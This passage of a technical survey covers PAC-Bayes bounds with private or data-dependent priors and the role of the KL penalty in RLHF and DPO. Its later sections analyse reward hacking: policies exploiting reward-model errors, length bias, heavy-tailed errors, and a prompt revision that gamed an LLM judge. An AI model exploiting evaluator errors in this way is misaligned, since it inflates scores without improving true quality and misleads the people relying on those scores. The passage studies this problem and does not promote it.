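They used an earlier form of the theorem, in which privacy adds $2\varepsilon^2$, about 0.002, to the right-hand side. They describe this as a contribution of 0.2% to the generalisation error, which is right for a classifier with almost no training error. But if the training error is 5%, an extra 0.002 on the kl scale raises the bound by about 1.5 percentage points.

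On the two-class version of MNIST, a convolutional network reached about 2% test error with a bound of about 3%, and it did not overfit random labels even after thousands of passes through the data. On the usual ten-class version, the test error was 3–8% and the bounds were about three percentage points higher. These bounds were good for neural networks at the time, but the classifiers had 5 to 10 times the error of the best MNIST models.

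CIFAR-10 was harder. The best run they highlight had about 6% training error, 19% test error and a bound of 32%. To fit the images at all, they had to accept much weaker privacy, with $\varepsilon=0.32$ by their formula. The privacy term is then about 0.20, which on its own turns a training error of 6% into a bound of 32%. When they raised $\tau$ further, the privacy term became so large that the bound could no longer distinguish real labels from random ones. Dziugaite and Roy had found the same weakness in the theorem of Lever and colleagues.

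All these figures rest on Dziugaite and Roy's assumption that SGLD had converged. They ran it far past the point where the training error settled, and they called the resulting bounds "optimistic". In support of the assumption, they note that the test error almost never exceeded a bound. But the test error could stay below a loose bound even if privacy failed moderately.

The CIFAR-10 run gives a rough check. The later theorem replaces $2\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon^2/2$, which puts the privacy term at about 0.05. The KL divergence can have contributed very little to the published bound of 32%, so the bound would fall to 17% or 18%, slightly below the measured test error of 19%. This is what one would expect if the sampler had not yet reached its private target, but the published figures are rounded, so the check isn't conclusive.

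Privacy also seems to be stricter than good generalisation requires. Ordinary Entropy-SGD generalised well at a noise setting of 0.01, but a private sampler at that setting would have $\varepsilon\approx2.7$, which is too large to give a useful bound. Dziugaite and Roy suggested looking for a weaker notion of stability.

### Privacy by construction

The convergence problem disappears if the training algorithm is private after any number of steps. Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) achieves this by *clipping* each example's gradient (shrinking it if it exceeds a set length) and adding Gaussian noise to the sum before every update. Google trained its language model VaultGemma this way. Because the noise is Gaussian, DP-SGD satisfies only *approximate* differential privacy, in which the inequality may fail by a small added probability $\delta_0$, and Dziugaite and Roy's theorem does not cover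 that case.

*From Privacy to Generalization* closed most of this gap in May 2026. It bounds the max-information of any algorithm with approximate privacy, using explicit constants, and shows that a finite bound can exist only if the slack $\alpha$ is at least $m\delta_0$. This is because an algorithm that publishes each training example with probability $\delta_0$ and otherwise reveals nothing still satisfies approximate privacy. It exposes at least one example with probability roughly $m\delta_0$. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha=0.025$, $\delta_0$ must be at most 0.0000025.

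The paper also improves the result for pure privacy, replacing $\varepsilon^2/2$ with $\varepsilon^2/8$. The table shows the difference for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. The risk columns give the bound for a classifier with no measured errors and a posterior equal to its prior.

| $\varepsilon$ | Nats added, Dziugaite and Roy | True risk at most | Nats added, *From Privacy to Generalization* | True risk at most |
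|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.11% | 1.5 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 65 | 0.74% | 26 | 0.35% |
| 0.3 | 494 | 4.9% | 153 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 5,148 | 40.3% | 1,386 | 13.0% |

No further improvement in the rate is possible, since earlier work had shown that max-information can grow in proportion to $m\varepsilon^2$.

Bounds that use the exact form of the noise are usually tighter than bounds derived from $\varepsilon$. Suppose a developer computes a weight vector and adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is $\sigma$ times the farthest one example could move the vector. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha=0.025$, the max-information is at most about 5 nats for $\sigma=100$ and about 216 nats for $\sigma=10$. The paper proves a similar result for DP-SGD when each example appears in only one batch. In that setting, taking more steps with smaller batches tightens the bound, an improvement the general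 privacy bounds don't reflect.

With priors trained by DP-SGD, the paper obtains non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks of up to 13 million parameters. The bounds assume that the examples are independent and that the code clips gradients and adds noise as described. An auditor can check the second assumption from the training code and settings, but not from the finished prior alone. The privacy guarantee covers one example at a time, so it is much weaker for a person who supplied many.

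### Stability without privacy

Differential privacy requires that the distribution of the algorithm's output change very little when one example changes. Other researchers have used weaker or different conditions.

*PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors* (Awasthi, Kale and colleagues, 2020) studies priors computed from the sample by a deterministic rule. Under its strongest condition, swapping one example changes the prior's weight on any predictor by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. A predictor drawn from the prior is therefore differentially private, whereas in Dziugaite and Roy's setting the prior itself is the private output. An empirical Gibbs distribution meets the condition with $\varepsilon=2\tau\Delta/m$. A Gaussian whose centre moves with the data does not, because the density ratio of two Gaussians with different centres is unbounded. For such priors, the paper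 gives bounds that use either the total difference between the priors before and after the swap or an approximate form of the strongest condition.

Their simplest bounds need $\varepsilon$ of order $1/m$ for the usual $1/\sqrt m$ rate, or about 0.0001 with 10,000 examples. The refined bounds allow $\varepsilon$ of about $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.01, but only if the class of predictors has low *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well its best member can match random labels. Large networks can match random labels almost perfectly, so the refined bounds are of little use for them. One refined bound also requires the prior to put a fixed minimum weight on every predictor, which is possible only with finitely many predictors.

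In practice, Awasthi and colleagues suggest running gradient descent briefly, centring the prior on the resulting weights, and then continuing training to get the posterior. The developer must know how far one example can move those early weights, and existing theorems bound this only under conditions on the loss and the step sizes. The paper reports no experiments.

In *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018) centre a Gaussian prior on the average of the learned weight vector over all samples. This prior does not depend on the observed sample, so it is valid, but like the oracle prior it is impossible to compute. The posterior is a Gaussian of the same width, centred on the weights learned from the observed sample. The bound requires only the distance between the two centres, which is small when the algorithm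 is stable.

The measure of stability is the *hypothesis sensitivity coefficient* $c$, the farthest that swapping one example can move the learned weights, over all possible samples. If $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of both Gaussians, the KL divergence is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{mc^2}{2\sigma^2}\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right)^2.$$

For support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the length of the weight vector, the coefficient $c$ is at most $2/(\lambda m)$. With 10,000 examples, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.025$, the KL divergence is at most 11 nats when $\lambda=0.1$ and about 1,100 nats when $\lambda=0.01$. A flexible classifier needs a small $\lambda$, which makes the bound much weaker. Still, the paper describes its bound as apparently the first based on stability to give non-trivial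 numbers.

Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, lets the prior depend on the sample after all. The paper covers any algorithm that draws a predictor with probability proportional to $e^{H(h,S)}$, where $H$ is a score called the Hamiltonian, a term from physics. If swapping an example changes every score only slightly, the exponential moment $\xi$ from the general theorem for sample-dependent priors stays small. For a loss between 0 and 1, a predictor drawn from a Gibbs posterior has a true risk at most

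$$\frac{\tau}{m}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

above its measured risk. With 10,000 examples, $\tau=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 11 percentage points, compared with 46 in the earlier result of Rivasplata and colleagues.

For a Gaussian prior centred on the learned weights, Maurer requires $12mc^2\le\sigma^2$, so that the prior is wide compared with how far the data can move them. The dependence on the sample then adds at most half a nat to the bound, but the method also doubles the KL divergence and the confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)$. The support vector machine with $\lambda=0.1$ would need $\sigma\ge 0.69$, about seven times the width in the previous example, and noise that wide could spoil the classifier.

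Both Gaussian results depend on $c$, which is a worst case over all possible samples. Retraining on altered data sets can show that a proposed value is too small, but only a proof can show that it is large enough. Such proofs exist for support vector machines and other penalised linear methods. Rivasplata and colleagues left finding $c$ for neural networks trained by SGD as an open problem. DP-SGD doesn't need $c$, because clipping limits each example's effect on an update and the added noise masks that limited effect.

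## What the KL distance from a reference model does and does not bound

Localization, sample splitting and private priors all involve a KL divergence between distributions over a model's weights. The penalty in preference training compares distributions over responses, so a bound on one divergence generally does not bound the other.

### Distance in weights and distance in responses

A PAC-Bayes bound divides $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ by the number of evaluation examples, so 100 nats can add little to the bound if there are many examples. The KL penalty used in training is not divided by a sample size. If a policy is 100 nats from its reference on some prompt, its typical response to that prompt is about $e^{100}$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

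The KL divergence between two models' response distributions can be zero while the KL divergence between the prior and posterior over their weights is large. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, leaves the probability of every response unchanged. But if the swap moves the weight vector by a distance of 1, and the prior and posterior are Gaussians with standard deviation 0.01 centred on the old and new weights, the KL divergence between the prior and posterior is 5,000 nats.

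If two randomised models draw fresh weights for every response, one from $Q$ and one from $P$, then on any prompt the KL divergence between their response distributions is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, because processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. So if the PAC-Bayes term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is small, the two randomised models respond similarly, but training with a strong KL penalty doesn't guarantee that this term is small.

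### A theorem that contains both

The theorem of Tang and colleagues shows what each divergence does. A developer samples $K$ responses from a trained policy to each of $n$ evaluation prompts, then uses a learned reward model to compute the average reward minus the KL penalty on this sample. The theorem bounds how far this estimate can be from the ideal value, which uses the true reward, the exact penalty and all possible prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is the sum of a sampling error, a reward shift error and a clipping error.

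The *sampling error* comes from having finitely many prompts and responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is at most

$$(1+2\beta b)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac8\delta}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac8\delta}{2nK}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $b$ is a clipping limit, explained below. This is the only part of the theorem that contains the PAC-Bayes divergence. Take 10,000 prompts with four responses each, $\beta=0.1$, $b=5$ and $\delta=0.05$. For a policy fixed in advance, the sampling error is at most 0.048. If the developer instead uses the evaluation sample to pick the best of 20 saved checkpoints, the price is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, and the limit rises to 0.060.

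The *reward shift error* arises because the policy produces different responses from those the reward model was trained on. It is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient $C$. If the prompts come from the same distribution and the reference model wrote the training responses, $C^2$ is the average, over the reference model's responses, of the squared ratio of policy probability to reference probability. $C$ is 1 when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge.

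The response-level divergence matters here, although it doesn't appear in this part of the theorem. By Jensen's inequality, $C$ is at least $e^{k/2}$ for a policy $k$ nats from the reference. With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, this part of the bound is therefore at least 0.27 at 2 nats and is vacuous from 4.6 nats. A small divergence doesn't guarantee a small $C$. A policy that assigns probability 0.001 to a response with probability $10^{-9}$ under the reference, and otherwise copies the reference, is only 0.013 nats away but has a $C$ of about 32.

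The *clipping error* comes from how training code estimates the penalty. The code averages the log ratio of policy to reference probability over sampled responses. A few rare responses can have huge ratios, so developers clip each log ratio to between $-b$ and $b$. This makes the estimate steadier but changes the objective, by at most $\beta$ times the average amount cut off. Tang and colleagues calculate the limit $b$ that gives the best trade-off, which would clip about 4.4% of the log ratios in the example above. They add that if a developer calculates this limit from the evaluation sample, the rule is only a heuristic, because the theorem treats $b$ as fixed.

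More evaluation prompts reduce only the sampling error. The reward shift and clipping errors stay where they are however many prompts the developer uses.

The proof needs a prior that is independent of the evaluation prompts and responses, and a reward model and reference that are fixed before those prompts are drawn. The reward model and reference need not be independent of each other, so the theorem allows a reference tuned on the same comparisons that trained the reward model, provided the evaluation prompts are new. The developer may even centre the prior on the reference's weights. Tang and colleagues give a formula for this kind of case, in which they approximate the last stage of training as random motion around an optimum and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the prior's centre.

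The sampling part of the guarantee can still hold when the reference model is tuned. But that part concerns the learned reward. Any mistakes that the reward model and the reference share appear only in the reward shift error, which nobody can compute without knowing the true reward.

### A guarantee without a prior

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use stability instead of PAC-Bayes. They study how much the trained policy's objective on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced. Their policy is a fixed reference reweighted by an exponential of the reward, so their analysis has no prior and no KL term measured in nats.

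If the training prompts cover nearly all the features that can occur, the gap between the trained policy and the best one provably shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts, whatever the number of reward features. If the prompts cover every feature and there are enough of them, training recovers the ideal parameters exactly from a finite sample.

That is possible because the analysis assumes that the learner sees the true reward of every response, with no reward model that could be wrong, and that this reward is a linear function of known features. The ideal parameters then give the best policy on every prompt, so the data only have to rule out the alternatives. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring reward model error could lead people to underestimate errors in practice, and that a stable algorithm will pass on any biases in its training data. Their experiments are simulations with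 a few dozen features. In the theory, stochastic gradient ascent needs about $n^4$ steps to match the best rate, or $10^{12}$ steps for 1,000 prompts.

The two papers therefore explain a good deal about unseen prompts but little about wrong scores, which are the main reason for having a penalty. We can apply the PAC-Bayes argument to responses instead of predictors to see what the penalty does about wrong scores.

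### Responses as hypotheses

Fix a prompt. Treat each response $y$ as a hypothesis, the reference model as the prior and the policy as the posterior. The reward model's error $e(y)$, its score minus the response's true value, takes the place of the gap between true and measured risk. The change-of-measure inequality from the proof of Maurer's bound then gives, for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\lambda e(y))\big]}{\lambda}.$$

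*TeamTR* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning groups of language models that work together, states the inequality in this form for a general function. The left-hand side is the average amount by which the reward model overrates the policy's responses. The KL penalty on the right-hand side plays the same role as in PAC-Bayes.

The inequality holds for any two distributions and any errors, so it still holds if someone tuned the reference on the same preferences, or even on the same scores. But its last term depends on the errors of the reference's responses, which we usually don't know, so we need some reason to believe that term is small.

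Independence is such a reason. Suppose the errors are random noise with a standard normal distribution, and someone fixed the reference before the noise arose. Whatever the reference looks like, the average of $\exp(\lambda e)$ under it is $\exp(\lambda^2/2)$ in expectation. If we put $\lambda^2/2$ in place of the last term and choose the best $\lambda$, the inequality becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

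When the KL divergence is the same for every draw of the noise, this holds on average over the noise.

### A thousand worthless responses

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, equally worthless and equally probable under the reference, and the reward model's scores are standard normal noise. A policy that always picks the top-scoring response has a KL distance of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, from the reference, so the formula bounds the average overestimate by 3.7. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.2 on average, so the bound holds and is not very loose.

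Now suppose someone had already tuned the reference on these scores, so that it puts half its weight on the top response and spreads the rest evenly. The policy and its overestimate of 3.2 are unchanged, but the policy's divergence from the reference is now only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so the formula gives a bound of only 1.2.

The original inequality still holds. At the formula's $\lambda$ of about 1.18, the last term should be 0.69 if the reference is independent of the scores. For the tuned reference it is about 3.2, because half the weight is on a response with an error of 3.2. With the correct value, the inequality gives a bound of 3.3, which is valid and tight. Tuning made the KL term smaller and the last term larger, as it did for the lookup tables that memorised coin flips.

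A divergence can also be small when the reference model wasn't tuned on the scores. If someone had put half the reference model's probability on one arbitrary response before any scores existed, a policy that always gave that response would also be 0.69 nats from the reference. Its overestimate would be zero on average, well within the limit of 1.2. As with any prior, the probabilities alone don't distinguish this case from the tuned one.

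The tuned reference can still be the better model. Suppose the responses now differ in true value, and these differences are also standard normal and independent of the noise. The top score among 1,000 is then about 4.6 on average, half from true value and half from noise. A reference tuned on the scores, with half its weight on the top-scoring response, is a much better model than the uniform one, and a policy that always gives that response is better still, at 2.3 points above the average response. The formula again allows an overestimate of 1.2, but the actual overestimate is 2.3, so the guarantee fails even though the tuning improved the model.

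### The best policy under the penalty

Always choosing the top response is an extreme policy. The best policy under the KL penalty is the *Gibbs policy*, which reweights the reference by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Researchers can calculate exactly how much reward it gains at a given penalty strength.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the gain in average score over the reference is

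$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)\big].$$

In the earlier example of two responses, a penalty strength of 1 raised the probability of the response that scored a point higher from 10% to 23%. This increases the average score by 0.13 points. The two divergences are 0.073 and 0.059 nats, which also add up to 0.13.

The gain in true value from training is the covariance, under the reference model, between a response's true value and the factor by which training multiplies its probability. If all the reference model's responses are equally good, this covariance is zero and training doesn't increase true value, though the measured score can still rise by as much as the KL penalty allows.

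We can see this with a very large pool of worthless responses and standard normal errors. At $\beta=1$, the average overestimate under the Gibbs policy is 1 and the policy's KL distance from the reference is 0.5 nats, so the overestimate equals the limit $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At $\beta=0.5$, the KL distance is 2 nats and the average overestimate is 2, which again equals the limit.

Suppose we now train at $\beta=1$, make the resulting policy the new reference, and train again at $\beta=1$ on the same scores. Reweighting twice by $\exp(r)$ is the same as reweighting once by $\exp(2r)$, so the final policy is the one a single round at $\beta=0.5$ would have given, with an overestimate of 2. But it is only 0.5 nats from its new reference, which seems to allow an overestimate of 1. The distances also don't add, since two steps of 0.5 nats took the policy 2 nats from the original reference.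 After five rounds the overestimate is 5, and the reported divergence is still 0.5 nats.

Developers can also optimise without changing the model, by sampling $n$ responses from the reference and keeping the one with the highest score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves under fairly general conditions that this *best-of-$n$* policy is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats from the reference. For 1,000 samples from a large pool that is 5.9 nats, one fewer than for always choosing the top response from a fixed set of 1,000, because the top response changes with each new batch of samples. The formula then allows an overestimate of 3.4, and the true average is still 3.2.

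### What a tuned reference still bounds

The square-root formula gives the right answer for each round of the repeated training if we read it as a limit on the *change* in error. In Mroueh's version, if a quantity has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference, its average under the policy differs from its average under the reference by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. In the second round the overestimate rose by 1, from 1 to 2, which is what 0.5 nats allow. Mroueh applies the inequality to the reward itself, where it limits how much any training method can gain. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the same inequality to limit the range of penalty strengths to search.

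If the errors lie in an interval of width $M$, no assumption about tails is needed. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the limit on the change as

$$M\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

With scores and true values both between 0 and 1, $M$ is at most 2, so a policy 0.02 nats from its reference has an average error within 0.2 of the reference's. This holds however the developer tuned the reference. To bound the policy's own error this way, one must know how large the reference's error is.

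Even this limit only caps how much the error could change. Wahi illustrates this with three worthless outputs and a reference that chooses evenly among them. The evaluator wrongly gives the second output a score of 1 and correctly gives the others 0, so the reference has an average overestimate of 0.33. A policy that moves most of its weight to the first output is 0.28 nats from the reference and has an average overestimate of only 0.15. Another policy, which moves a little weight from the third output to the second, is 0.013 nats away and has an average overestimate of 0.40. The second policy is about 20 times closer to the reference but exploits the evaluator more, so a developer can't rank policies by safety from their divergences alone.

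### When errors have heavy tails

In the examples so far, the last term was finite because the noise was normal or the errors were bounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with heavier tails, for which the average of $\exp(\lambda e)$ is infinite at every $\lambda$, so the inequality gives no limit. They prove that no bound on the average score in terms of the divergence is possible if the scores are heavy-tailed under the reference, because some policy then has an average score as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like.

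A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can still have a large average overestimate if very large errors are not rare enough under the reference. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ under the reference is $1/t^2$, so errors above a million have probability $10^{-12}$. A policy that raises this probability to $10^{-5}$ adds at least 10 to its average overestimate, but its divergence from the reference can be only 0.00015 nats. If the errors were standard normal, the same divergence would allow an increase of only about 0.017. Using an independent reference doesn't help, because the problem comes from the shape of the error distribution.

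Real reward models seem to be harder to exploit. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with one of them. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random sequences. The researchers then searched for sequences that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would be at a KL distance of 13 nats from the chat model, yet it would gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

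This evidence comes from two fairly small models and one search method, and it concerns scores because nobody can observe the errors directly. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough raises the optimal policy's true value to any level. They think real errors probably violate the independence condition.

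### Errors that are not noise

The thousand-response example assumes that the reward model's errors are random. A reward model retrained on fresh comparisons from the same raters would make different errors, and the old winner, which scored 3.2, would now score about zero on average. An independent reference can favour such errors only by chance, which is why independence keeps the last term small.

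Some errors would recur every time. Suppose that raters overvalue long answers, and that the reward model learns to give an extra point for every 100 words, though length adds nothing to a response's true value. Suppose also that the reference was not tuned on any comparisons, and that the lengths of its answers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. The Gibbs policy at $\beta=0.5$ writes answers of 250 words on average. At $\beta=0.25$ the average is 300 words, and the average overestimate is one point higher than the reference's. The divergences are 0.5 and 2 nats, and the bound on the change in the overestimate holds with equality in both cases. The penalty reduces the drift toward long answers, but the reference's independence from the comparisons has no effect on that drift.

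The reward model can overrate a reference model's responses even when the reference is independent of the comparisons. Suppose another reference learned from demonstrations averaging 400 words, by writers who never saw a comparison. The reward model would overrate its responses by 2 points relative to 200-word answers before preference training begins, when the divergence is zero. The formula for independent noise would bound this overestimate at zero.

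One of Wahi's numerical examples shows how much the outcome depends on where such an error lies. Of five possible outputs, the base model gives the worst a probability of 50% and another poor one 0.5%. One evaluator overrates the rare output by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always gives that output is $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats, from the base model, so a KL penalty makes the error hard to exploit. A second evaluator overrates the common output by the same 0.9, and always giving that one is only 0.69 nats from the base model. This is the same distance as for the tuned reference with its thousand responses, but here nobody tuned the base model on the scores. In Wahi's calculation, a policy restricted to a narrow family of changes raises the second evaluator's score to 0.87 while the true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04, and the policy is only about 0.44 nats from the base model.

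Wahi also reports a case from a production system in which an automated process revised a prompt to score better with a language-model judge. One revision copied vocabulary the judge favoured, which raised the pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects. This is indirect evidence about preference training because no weights changed, though a judge's preference for certain words is the same kind of error as a rater's preference for length.

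Averaging several reward models reduces only some of their errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy trained on the average of $n$ reward models approaches the ideal one at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. That can work only for errors that differ from model to model and average out to zero. Wahi points out that a panel of evaluators may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, which averaging does not remove.

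A valid PAC-Bayes bound wouldn't reveal a shared preference either. Suppose a developer uses fresh comparisons from the same raters and an independent prior to bound how often a reward model predicts the wrong winner of a comparison. The true risk in that bound is the error rate against those raters' choices, so a reward model that rewards length exactly as much as the raters do makes no mistake by this measure. The bound covers the sampling error in learning what the raters prefer, but not the difference between what they prefer and what is good, which more comparisons from the same people won't reduce.

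## Which training procedures make the reference depend on the preference data

In the example of the thousand worthless responses, the policy exploited the same scores that had been used to tune the reference. Some training procedures tune the reference in a similar way, depending on the order in which developers train the reference, sample responses and collect labels.

PAC-Bayes can bound how often a preference-trained model misranks a new pair of responses. The evaluation data are the labelled pairs, and the prior and posterior are Gaussians centred on the weights of the reference model and the trained policy, respectively. A model trained with DPO ranks two responses by its implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested this ranking on held-out pairs in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*.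 For a model based on Mistral 7B, it agreed with the labels on about 75% of the pairs, so the measured risk would be about 25%. Ranking by the policy's likelihood alone agreed on about 60%.

The reference appears twice in this bound, as the centre of the prior and inside the implicit reward, so switching to a data-free prior is not enough if the labels have shaped the reference. The same policy weights could still rank a pair differently depending on the sample, and step 1 of the proof of Maurer's bound requires a predictor that is the same for every sample.

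### Freezing the reference before collecting labels

In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, developers finish training the reference before they sample responses from it and collect labels. The pairs depend heavily on the reference because it generated every response, but the labels can't influence the reference because its weights are already fixed.

That is enough for the proof because, given the reference's weights, each example is a fresh draw of a prompt from the pool, two responses from the reference, and a label from a rater. The prior is the same for every sample this process could produce, so the swap of averages in step 2 is valid. The resulting bound covers new pairs generated by the reference but not pairs generated by the trained policy, which may be quite different.

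The prompts also have to be new to the reference. If developers trained it on written answers to the same prompts, its training data already includes part of each evaluation example. AlpacaFarm, a widely used set of instructions for simulating preference training, avoids this with separate splits: 10,000 instructions for supervised fine-tuning, 20,000 for preference labels, 20,000 for optimising the policy and 2,000 for validation. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so with five pairs per prompt, the safe choice for $m$ is the number of prompts.

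Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, followed this order in some of their experiments. They sampled six responses to each prompt from instruction-tuned models in Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, scored the responses with a reward model, and kept the best and worst as a pair. This selection doesn't make the pairs depend on each other, because the choice for each prompt uses only that prompt's responses. However, outsiders usually can't check whether the company that built a model had already trained it on those prompts.

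The pairs don't have to come from the reference. In many experiments, developers fine-tune a base model on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations, and then run DPO on UltraFeedback, a separate set of about 61,000 labelled pairs. Other language models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 scored four of them for each prompt. The version that most researchers use pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three at random. A reference trained only on UltraChat was trained on none of these labels. Liu and colleagues found that their supervised Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher likelihood in only 43.5% of held-out pairs. The figure is probably below 50% because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer responses, and every extra word lowers a response's total likelihood.

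### Fitting the reference to the preferred responses

Sometimes developers have a public set of labelled pairs but not the model that wrote the responses. For this case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest making a reference by fine-tuning some other model on the preferred response in each pair:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\big[\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$. They did this with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which contain 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of responses from an unnamed language model. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred responses only, made the result the reference, and ran DPO from there.

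This step helps because DPO works best when its reference could plausibly have generated the responses in the data, and an off-the-shelf model might assign them very low probability. But it also makes the reference depend on every label. If a rater had chosen the other response in a pair, fine-tuning would have raised that response's probability instead. A prior centred on this reference has the same defect as the lookup tables, although one round of fine-tuning memorises far less than a table does.

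The procedure still produced a good model. GPT-4 chose the DPO model's responses over the preferred responses in the data more than half of the time, and DPO was the only method with low compute requirements in the comparison to achieve this. The comparison used the test split, so it is valid even though the reference depends on the training pairs. That dependence is a problem for a guarantee computed from the training pairs themselves.

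The fallback has since become routine. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) used it for Pythia models of three sizes, on the Anthropic dialogues and a set of Reddit posts with summaries. Rafailov and colleagues had not needed it for the Reddit data because they had a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The labelled pairs came from a different, similarly trained model.

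### Using an optimised policy as the reference

Pre-DPO makes the dependence deliberate. Pan and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Take the supervised model as the starting policy and, if the method needs one, as the reference.
2. Train the policy on the preference data with DPO or with SimPO, a similar method that uses no reference model.
3. Make the resulting policy the new reference, which they call the guiding reference.
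4. Go back to the supervised model and train it again with DPO on the same data, using the guiding reference.

The reasoning comes from how DPO weights its examples. On each pair, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\Big),$$

where $y_l$ is the rejected response and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. When the policy and the reference start out identical, the two terms cancel and every pair gets a weight of 0.5. A guiding reference breaks the tie. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the supervised model finds both responses in a pair equally likely. If the guiding reference favours the preferred response by 20 nats, the pair's weight is 0.73, and if it favours the rejected one by 20 nats, the weight is 0.27. So the second round concentrates on the pairs whose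 labels the first round managed to learn, and plays down those that conflict with the rest.

For the exact solution, the effects of training twice on the same labels add up, as in the earlier example of repeated rounds. For the Llama instruction-tuned model, the best $\beta$ was 0.05 in both rounds, which in theory is the same as one round at 0.025. Real training stops long before it reaches the exact solution, so the weighting of examples can make a difference. But in theory, the final policy's divergence from its guiding reference understates how far the labels have moved it, because that reference was already trained on them.

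Pan and colleagues tested the method on four models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, each with two kinds of guiding reference. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of about 800 instructions in which GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a GPT-4 answer, and Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark. Pre-DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for response length, by an average of 2.5 points, with gains in all eight comparisons. On Arena-Hard the average gain was 2.6 points, with a slight loss in one of the eight comparisons. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary DPO with two passes through the data uses as much computation and scored 35.2% on the Llama instruction-tuned model, against 39.3% for Pre-DPO.

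They also tested whether the guiding reference needs to be trained on the same data as the final model. They split UltraFeedback at random into halves A and B, trained a guiding reference on each, and then ran the final training on each half with each reference. They started from a supervised Qwen model with 3 billion parameters.

| Final training on | Reference | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, raw |
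|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | Supervised model | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Half A | Tuned on A | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| Half A | Tuned on B | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Half B | Supervised model | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Half B | Tuned on B | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Half B | Tuned on A | 13.8% | 12.7% |

The reference tuned on the same half did better both times, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that guiding references work better on data they were already tuned on.

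Gaps this small can hardly support that conclusion. Ordinary DPO scored 11.6% on one random half and 13.9% on the other, a 2.3-point difference due only to chance differences in the split and the training run. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points for scores on the same benchmark, and Pan and colleagues give no error bars.

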